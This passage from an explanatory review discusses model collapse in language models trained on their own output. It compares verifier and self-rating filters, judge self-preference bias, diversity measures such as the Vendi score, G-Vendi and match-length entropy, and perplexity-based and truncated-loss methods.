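| SantaCoder, HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2, HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 12.2 |
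| Code Llama, HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 15.9 |
| SantaCoder, MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| StarCoder2, MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 7.4 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 | 7.1 |
| Code Llama, MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.8 |

Every model ended well below its starting score under every rule. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training requires checks that do not depend on the model being trained, but their results support this only in part. Self-rating gave the highest final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a fixed check came first for two models, and no review came first for the other two.

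The HumanEval+ rankings are also fragile. Self-rating's lead in those three models is only three or four of the 164 problems, and after round 4 self-rating was not the best rule for any of the four models. In another experiment, the researchers reversed some of the compile check's decisions at random. With 5% reversed, the model kept 4% of its original score on HumanEval, the version with fewer tests per problem. With 20% reversed, it kept 26%, slightly more than the 23% it kept with no reversals. The added mistakes are unlikely to have helped, so chance probably had a large effect on single runs.

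The fixed checks were weak examples of external review because neither tested whether a program did what the prompt asked. At round 5, about 90% of the Qwen2.5-Coder programs that passed the compile check also counted as executable, compared with 33% without review. This measure can be generous. In a separate analysis of programs from the first compile-checked round, 88% counted as executable, but only 12% ran without an error, and the other 76% stopped because a software library was missing.

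The filters also differed in how many candidates they needed. For Qwen2.5-Coder in round 5, the compile check needed 5,568 candidates to supply 5,000 programs, while self-rating needed 20,000 because it always discarded three quarters. Adding a little verified data did not prevent the decline either. In one test, the model kept 36% of its starting score without review, 25% with programs filtered by execution, and 18% when 5% of the data were fresh verified examples.

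Song and colleagues also prove when self-approval is equivalent to no filter. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the model gives all the programs it is likely to write the same chance of acceptance, κ. The accepted share Z is then also κ, and

q = p × κ/κ = p.

Even if κ is only 25%, the model trains on the same distribution as it would without review. The theorem describes a limiting case, and the experiments do not clearly show a model reaching it. Self-rating scores reportedly rose while correctness fell, but the filter kept the top quarter of programs in every round, so higher scores did not let more programs through. Showing that the selection had become meaningless would have required comparing it with a random quarter.

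A model reviewer can also accept nearly the same distribution of programs as an external reviewer. If their acceptance probabilities never differ by more than ε, and the external reviewer accepts at least a share z of the programs for each prompt, the total difference between the two accepted distributions is at most 2ε/(z − ε). With ε = 5% and z = 50%, this bound is 0.22, so the two distributions place at most 11% of their probability on different programs. With z = 10%, the bound is 2, which is the largest possible difference, so it guarantees nothing. Small errors by the model reviewer therefore matter most when good programs are rare.

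### How filters narrow the data

A filter can reduce variety even if every answer it accepts is correct. Suppose 10% of a model's correct answers to tax questions explain the rule through an example and the rest state it directly. If the filter accepts answers with examples half as often as direct ones, and each new model reproduces the proportions in the accepted data, the odds of an answer using an example start at 1 to 9 and halve every round. The share of answers with examples falls to 5.3% after one round, 2.7% after two and 1.4% after three.

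Generating more answers does not prevent this loss, because chance plays no part in it, but keeping human data does help. If human answers make up half the training data in every round, and 10% of them use the rarer style, that style's share levels off at about 6.7%.

A slight preference has a large effect if the filter applies it repeatedly. If an answer's chance of acceptance is r, then t rounds multiply its original probability by r^t, apart from rescaling. If one answer has a 90% chance of acceptance and another has 80%, the odds of the first against the second grow about tenfold in 20 rounds. Yi and colleagues describe a result by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) for retraining on answers that people or a reward function select. With unlimited data, the model ends up producing only the answers with the highest reward. This maximizes the average reward, but good answers that score slightly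 lower disappear.

The quality filter in the study by Guo and colleagues helped preserve the variety of sentence constructions. It measured whether texts communicated clearly and kept 70% of them, which probably removed many of the degraded texts that would have reduced variety in later rounds. Filtering therefore preserves variety when it mainly removes faulty texts, but reduces it when it mainly chooses between acceptable ones, which happens more often as the generator improves.

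### Judges that favour familiar answers

Model judges can favor answers for reasons unrelated to quality. Song and colleagues report that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to give higher scores to text they wrote themselves. In a self-training loop, this can strengthen the generator's usual style. As that style narrows, the range of answers the model rates highly may narrow too.

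Preference leakage arises when the judge and the generator are closely related, for example because one learned from the other or both belong to the same model family. A student model trained on the generator's answers picks up its style, and the judge may then score the student higher for that style. If the developer uses the same judge to filter the data and to test the student, the test can show an improvement that users would not notice.

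A judge's bias toward its own model family can also cancel the benefit of using several generators. Suppose two equally accurate models each write half of a dataset, and the judge accepts 80% of answers from the model in its own family but 60% from the other. After one round, answers in the style of the judge's family make up 57% of the accepted data. If later models copy this mix and the same judge filters each round, that share reaches 70% after three rounds.

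Choosing a judge from another family reduces these risks but does not ensure good selection. Llama 3 was a poor filter for summaries by Llama 2, even though they are different models. When Guo and colleagues repeated their experiment with a judge from an unrelated family, Flan-T5-XL, the final score for the match between meaning and structure was almost the same (0.47 instead of 0.48), so their quality filter's benefit on that measure did not depend on a judge related to the generator. Even an unbiased judge of content cannot remove the hidden signals of subliminal learning.

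A developer can test a judge by giving it correct answers from several groups, such as common and rare topics or different styles, and comparing the acceptance rates. If it accepts 90% of correct answers about salaries but only 45% of those about cross-border pensions, selecting the best answers within each topic will stop the second topic from shrinking. Yi and colleagues selected images separately for each digit because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated. Such quotas protect only the groups that the developer has defined, and they can admit wrong answers where the generator is weak. If only 57% of the pension answers are correct, keeping 80% of them admits at least 23 wrong answers for every 100 generated.

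## Measuring variety and selecting for it

A verifier that reads one example at a time can accept 1,000 correct questions about the same cross-border commuter, because repetition is a property of the whole set. If a developer ranks datasets by the average score of their examples, 1,000 copies of the single best example will rank first. To find out whether the tax assistant's data are narrow, the developer has to compare the examples with one another or with a list of what they should cover.

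Ordinary test results may not reveal a loss of variety either. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that a model's coverage of the tail of the distribution can shrink over rounds of training while its loss, perplexity and accuracy look stable or even improve.

### Five measures of variety

The share of distinct n-grams is the number of different n-word sequences in a dataset divided by the total number. "File the form" and "file the return" contain four two-word sequences, three of them different, which gives 75%. The share falls as a dataset grows because common phrases recur, so only datasets of similar length are comparable. It also measures only wording, so a hundred paraphrases of one tax question can score well, as can the strings of symbols that one model produced in Liu and Han's experiment.

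Average embedding similarity compares meanings instead, but it barely changes once a dataset has more than a few subjects. If two texts have a similarity of 1 when they share a subject and 0 otherwise, the average is about 0.10 with ten equally common subjects and 0.05 with twenty. It can also be a poor predictor of how much training on a text harms a model. In the OLMo 2 self-training experiment, the least varied text by this measure lowered the smaller model's score the least.

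The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different texts. For n texts, take the n × n table of their similarities and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ_i of this table are never negative and add up to 1, and the score is

exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i).

Like the branching factor, this score is e raised to an entropy. For four completely different texts, all four eigenvalues are 1/4 and the score is 4. If three texts are identical and one differs, the eigenvalues are 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the score is about 1.75. Four identical texts score 1. Doubling the number of equally common subjects doubles the score, which makes it easier to interpret than the average similarity. But rare cases barely affect it, just as they barely affect the chance that two draws differ. Losing a subject that accounts for 1 in 1,000 examples lowers the score by less than 1%.

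Counting tags or taxonomy leaves shows which listed subjects are missing from the data, and people can interpret the result. The count misses subjects that are not on the list and ignores repetition within a leaf.

A developer can also test the trained model on rare cases. This requires a separate set of questions, because a general test of 1,000 questions would contain only about one on cross-border work. With 200 such questions and an accuracy of around 60%, the margin of error is about seven points either way. The test measures the ability the developer cares about, but the developer can run it only after paying for training, and it covers only the cases somebody thought to include.

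### Near-duplicates, clusters and tags

The simplest way to make a dataset more varied is to remove near-copies, as Self-Instruct did with ROUGE-L. A million examples form about 500 billion pairs, so large pipelines use MinHash to avoid comparing them all. MinHash breaks each text into overlapping sequences of a few words, converts every sequence into a random-looking number, and keeps the smallest. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined sequences that appear in both. The program repeats this with, for example, 100 different conversions, splits the 100 resulting numbers into 20 groups of five, and compares two texts only if all five numbers match in at least one group. Texts that share 80% of their sequences almost always meet this condition, while texts that share 30% meet it about 5% of the time.

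Like Self-Instruct's filter, MinHash misses paraphrases. It can also remove useful training examples, since two tax calculations that differ only in the salary have almost identical text.

Clustering on embeddings can catch paraphrases. The developer sorts the examples into clusters with similar meanings and keeps the same number from each. If 40% of the examples fall into one of 100 clusters, that cluster's share drops to 1%. Rare subjects benefit only if they form clusters of their own. Suppose 100,000 questions include 100 about cross-border work, which share a cluster with 900 ordinary pension questions. Keeping 100 random questions from each of the 100 clusters leaves 10,000 questions, about ten of them on cross-border work, which is the same 0.1% share as before.

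InsTag, a 2023 method by Lu and colleagues, makes the groups explicit by having a language model tag each instruction with the topics and intentions it involves. Selection starts with the instructions that have the most tags and keeps an instruction only if it adds a tag not yet covered. If the first instruction has the tags "pension", "residence" and "deadline", one with only "pension" and "residence" is dropped, but one with "deadline" and "penalty" is kept because "penalty" is new. The method favours complicated requests as well as varied ones, so a gain from the selected data may not come from variety alone.

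### Variety in what the model learns

Two questions can look different and still teach the same thing. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, therefore compared examples by their gradients, which describe how training on each example would change a model's weights. If g(z) is the gradient of the loss on training example z, a small training step on z lowers the loss on a test question z′ roughly in proportion to

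g(z) · g(z′).

Examples whose gradients point in the same direction help with the same test questions, so a dataset with varied gradients should help with more kinds of question. G-Vendi is the Vendi score of a dataset's gradients, which are computed with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters, scaled to the same length, and compressed to 1,024 numbers each.

To see which measures predict performance, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions and 1.5 million examples of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They drew 300 subsets that differed in variety and trained a model on each. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the subsets matched the ranking of the trained models by performance on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task. A value of 1 is a perfect match, and −1 is the exact reverse.

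| Measure | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of skill tags | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average embedding dissimilarity | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

All the direct measures of variety were useful, and G-Vendi was the best on both tasks. Perplexity was the least reliable, because higher perplexity correlated with better results in language inference but worse results in mathematics.

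Embeddings can even rank two datasets in the wrong order. Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. With 10,000 problems from each set, the set with more personas had a higher Vendi score on embeddings (24.5 against 22.0) but a lower G-Vendi score (51.9 against 63.2). Models trained on the set with more personas reached 38% of a reference model's performance, against 55% for the other set. Varying the personas changed the stories around the problems more than the reasoning needed to solve them.

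Models trained on 10,000 varied examples also often did better on unfamiliar benchmarks than models trained on 100,000 less varied ones. The amount of data mattered more on tests that resembled the original example problems. Most of the mathematics results come from a model with one billion parameters, although a smaller comparison with other student models found a similar pattern. It remains unclear how well G-Vendi would work for open-ended writing or advice.

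Prismatic Synthesis uses the gradients while generating data. In each round, a program sorts the existing problems into clusters by gradient, a model writes new problems from five examples, and the program keeps only those that fall into the smaller half of the clusters. For mathematics, another model wrote three solutions to each problem, and at least two had to agree. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting million problems averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 72.8%, although its teacher was about 20 times larger than the model that wrote the solutions for Prismatic Synthesis.

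The two models' training data differed in many ways, so we can learn little about the effect of variety from that comparison. A better comparison used several ways of generating up to 100,000 problems. Accuracy levelled off at 50,000 to 100,000 problems with plain example prompts and with personas, but kept rising with Prismatic Synthesis. Personas helped most below 5,000 problems.

### Selecting by match length

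Gradients and embeddings require a model. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, selected text with a formula that needs only the words. It estimates entropy from how soon each stretch of a document becomes new. At word i, Λ_i is the length of the shortest sequence starting there that has not appeared earlier in the document. For a document of n words, the estimate in bits per word is

n log₂ n / (Λ_1 + Λ_2 + … + Λ_n).

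In "file the form then file the form again", the first four words are new, so each has Λ = 1. Starting at the second "file", the shortest sequence that has not occurred before is all four remaining words, so Λ = 4. The last three words have Λ = 3, 2 and 1. The sum is 14 and the estimate is 24/14, or 1.7 bits per word. Eight different words would give 24/8, or 3. Long repeated passages make the sum large and the entropy estimate low. Scoring a 1,500-word document takes less than a hundredth of a second.

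Mitchell ran three chains of six rounds, all starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each round the current model wrote 80 long documents, two on each of 40 topics, divided equally among encyclopedic, scientific, conversational and creative writing. Training then continued on 40 of these documents, ten from each category. One chain kept a random half. Another kept the documents for which the model's own next-token probabilities had the highest average entropy, and the third kept those with the highest match-length entropy. No chain received any human text. The table describes the documents written in the sixth round and gives changes relative to random selection.

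| Measure | Random half | Highest model entropy | Highest match-length entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-length entropy (bits per word) | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word sequences | – | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | – | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word sequences | – | −3% | −19% |

The gains in the last column were statistically significant. Selecting documents by the model's own entropy raised the match-length estimate but did not significantly improve the other three measures. After one round, the spread of the model's entropy scores across documents had shrunk from 2.17 to 0.13, so the ranking depended largely on noise. Other methods that used no model also did less well. Keeping the documents that a standard compression program could shrink least raised distinct three-word sequences by 17%, and selecting directly for few repeated four-word sequences had no measurable benefit.

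Match-length selection slowed the decline but did not stop it. The 40 documents it chose from the original model's output averaged 3.98 bits per word, compared with 1.43 in the sixth round. The samples are also small. Each result is based on 80 documents from one chain, so the significance tests account for variation between documents but not for chance variation between chains. The three methods ranked in the same order in a repeat with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

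More varied text did not make the models more capable. Accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell from 73% to between 65% and 66% in all three chains. Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, were also about the same across the chains. A model judge rated the texts from the match-length chain slightly higher for following instructions, so the extra variety was probably not just incoherence.

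Like every method that scores examples separately, the formula does not measure repetition between examples, so forty copies of one varied essay would all get the same high score. Documents in the match-length chain repeated themselves less than those in the other two chains, but overlapped with one another slightly more. Mitchell suggests removing near-duplicates before applying the filter.

### Training on text that surprises the model

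Mitchell's result seems to conflict with *Learning by Surprise* (2026), in which Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues found that a model's own predictions were a good basis for selection. They ran ten rounds of generation and training with four models of up to 8 billion parameters. In each round, the current model continued 1,000 human-written openings of 64 tokens, and these texts were added to a pool of 15,000 human documents (Wikipedia articles, BBC news and scientific abstracts). They then recalculated the model's perplexity on every document in the pool and trained it on the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity.

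With this method, Llama 2 7B's wording stayed about as varied as when it trained on random human documents, and it scored slightly higher on HellaSwag. It was also the least likely to put nearly all its probability on one next token. When it trained only on its latest output, its HellaSwag accuracy fell by about 23% of the starting value.

The method does not require authorship labels, but 97 to 100% of the documents it selected in every round were human-written. About two fifths of the pool was model-written by the last round. The main experiment therefore shows that perplexity can pick human text out of a mixture. It leaves open whether selecting surprising text can keep a chain from degrading when all the text is generated, the condition under which model entropy failed in Mitchell's experiment.

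A smaller test supports the underlying idea more directly. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 texts generated by Llama 2 into ten groups by perplexity and trained a separate copy of the model on each. Copies trained on higher-perplexity groups concentrated less of their probability on a few tokens. The same was true for human-written text. The test covered one round of training and measured how spread out the predictions were, but not their accuracy.

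How surprising a text is to the model also depends on what the model has just learned. After a round with many news articles, news became more predictable and abstracts made up more of the next selection. A perplexity score calculated once at the start would not reflect this shift.

### Ignoring predictable tokens

*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, applies a similar idea to single tokens. It changes the training loss and leaves the data alone. Its truncated cross-entropy sets a token's loss to zero if the model already gives that token a probability above 90%, so training concentrates on tokens that are harder for the model to predict.

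They tested this on Llama and Gemma models with one billion parameters. In each of six rounds, the newest model rewrote all the earlier text, and they added new human text. They report that models tolerate "over 2.3× more synthetic data" before they collapse. That figure comes from a test of choosing between a true and a false continuation of a passage, where guessing would score 50%. On the text that had been through every rewrite, accuracy dropped below 75% between the first and second rewrites with the ordinary loss, and after about three with the truncated one. The 2.3 is therefore a ratio of how many rewrites it took to reach a chosen threshold, and does not mean that a training set can safely contain 2.3 times as much generated text. The paper's conclusion gives the ratio as 1.7.

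Results on general benchmarks are less striking. In the experiment on Wikipedia text, the Llama model trained with the truncated loss averaged 61.1% on three tests after the last round, compared with 59.4% for the ordinary loss. But the truncated loss was already 1.9 points ahead in the first round, when all the text was human-written, so its lead did not grow as generated text accumulated.

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) tested the same loss on Qwen3-1.7B, training it for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 questions. Accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 57% with either loss, so there was no decline in knowledge to prevent. The ordinary loss made the model overconfident, but the truncated loss largely avoided this.

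They also found a cheaper way to keep the answers varied. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution p, the average gradient is

Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Chance can still remove rare answers, as in the copier example, but nothing pushes the model steadily towards common ones. The usual loop breaks this rule by cutting off unlikely tokens with top-p sampling and by training on each answer more than once. With two passes and top-p 0.95, the entropy of the model's answers fell by 60% over four rounds. With one pass and no top-p, it stayed level, although only one run tested this combination.

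### Why the results are hard to compare

*Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on collapse is fragmented because studies use different measures, tools and kinds of test. The four experiments above are a fair example of this fragmentation.

| Experiment | Training text | What counted as decline |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Generated only | Repetition and smaller vocabulary within documents |
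| Gambetta and colleagues | Chosen from human and generated text | Less varied words, concentrated predictions, lower HellaSwag accuracy |
| Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues | Rewritten text plus new human text | Failure to tell true continuations from false ones, lower benchmark scores |
| Sumit and colleagues | Generated answers to fixed questions | Overconfidence, lower accuracy |

A method that succeeds in one row can appear useless in another because the measures differ. Match-length selection helped on Mitchell's measures of wording, but a study that measured only HellaSwag would have found no effect. The studies also differed in the share of human text and in the amount of text per round, which ranged from 40 long documents to thousands of short answers.

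Minchev and colleagues are building a framework, collapsebench, that runs data selection, training and generation with shared settings, so that researchers can change one part at a time. In its first tests of continued pretraining, accuracy fell consistently over the rounds when much of the data was synthetic. Realistic curation of that data only partly reduced this decline.

### Rare cases and errors look alike

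An unusual answer may describe a rare rule correctly, or it may be wrong. Fu and colleagues propose keeping the outputs in which the model is most confident, rather than the surprising ones, and prove that this can prevent collapse under their assumptions. Sumit and colleagues tried a simple version in a single run, and the model became more overconfident when trained on the more confident half of the answers than when trained on a random half. Confidence also became a worse guide to correctness in their ordinary chains, where accuracy on the fifth of test questions with the highest model confidence fell from 87% to 80%.

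Suppose that 10,000 tax answers include 100 correct ones about rare cases and 300 errors, and that the 1,000 most surprising answers contain 90 of the rare cases and 240 of the errors. Keeping only those 1,000 for training raises the share of rare cases from 1% to 9%, but also raises the share of errors from 3% to 24%. Keeping the other 9,000 instead lowers the share of errors to 0.7% but leaves only ten rare cases. An upper limit on perplexity, which Gambetta and colleagues suggest for excluding random text, would not separate the errors from the rare cases, because a wrong filing deadline is no more surprising than an unusual pension rule. KITE's rule of leaving out the most uncertain questions has the same problem.

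A verifier can remove many of the errors afterwards. If it accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, under 7% of the surprising answers it keeps will be wrong. But a verifier that is stricter with rare topics also discards many of the rare cases. Having specialists read the 1,000 surprising answers would work better. It would take a tenth of the work of checking the whole set and catch 240 of the 300 errors without losing any of the 90 rare cases.
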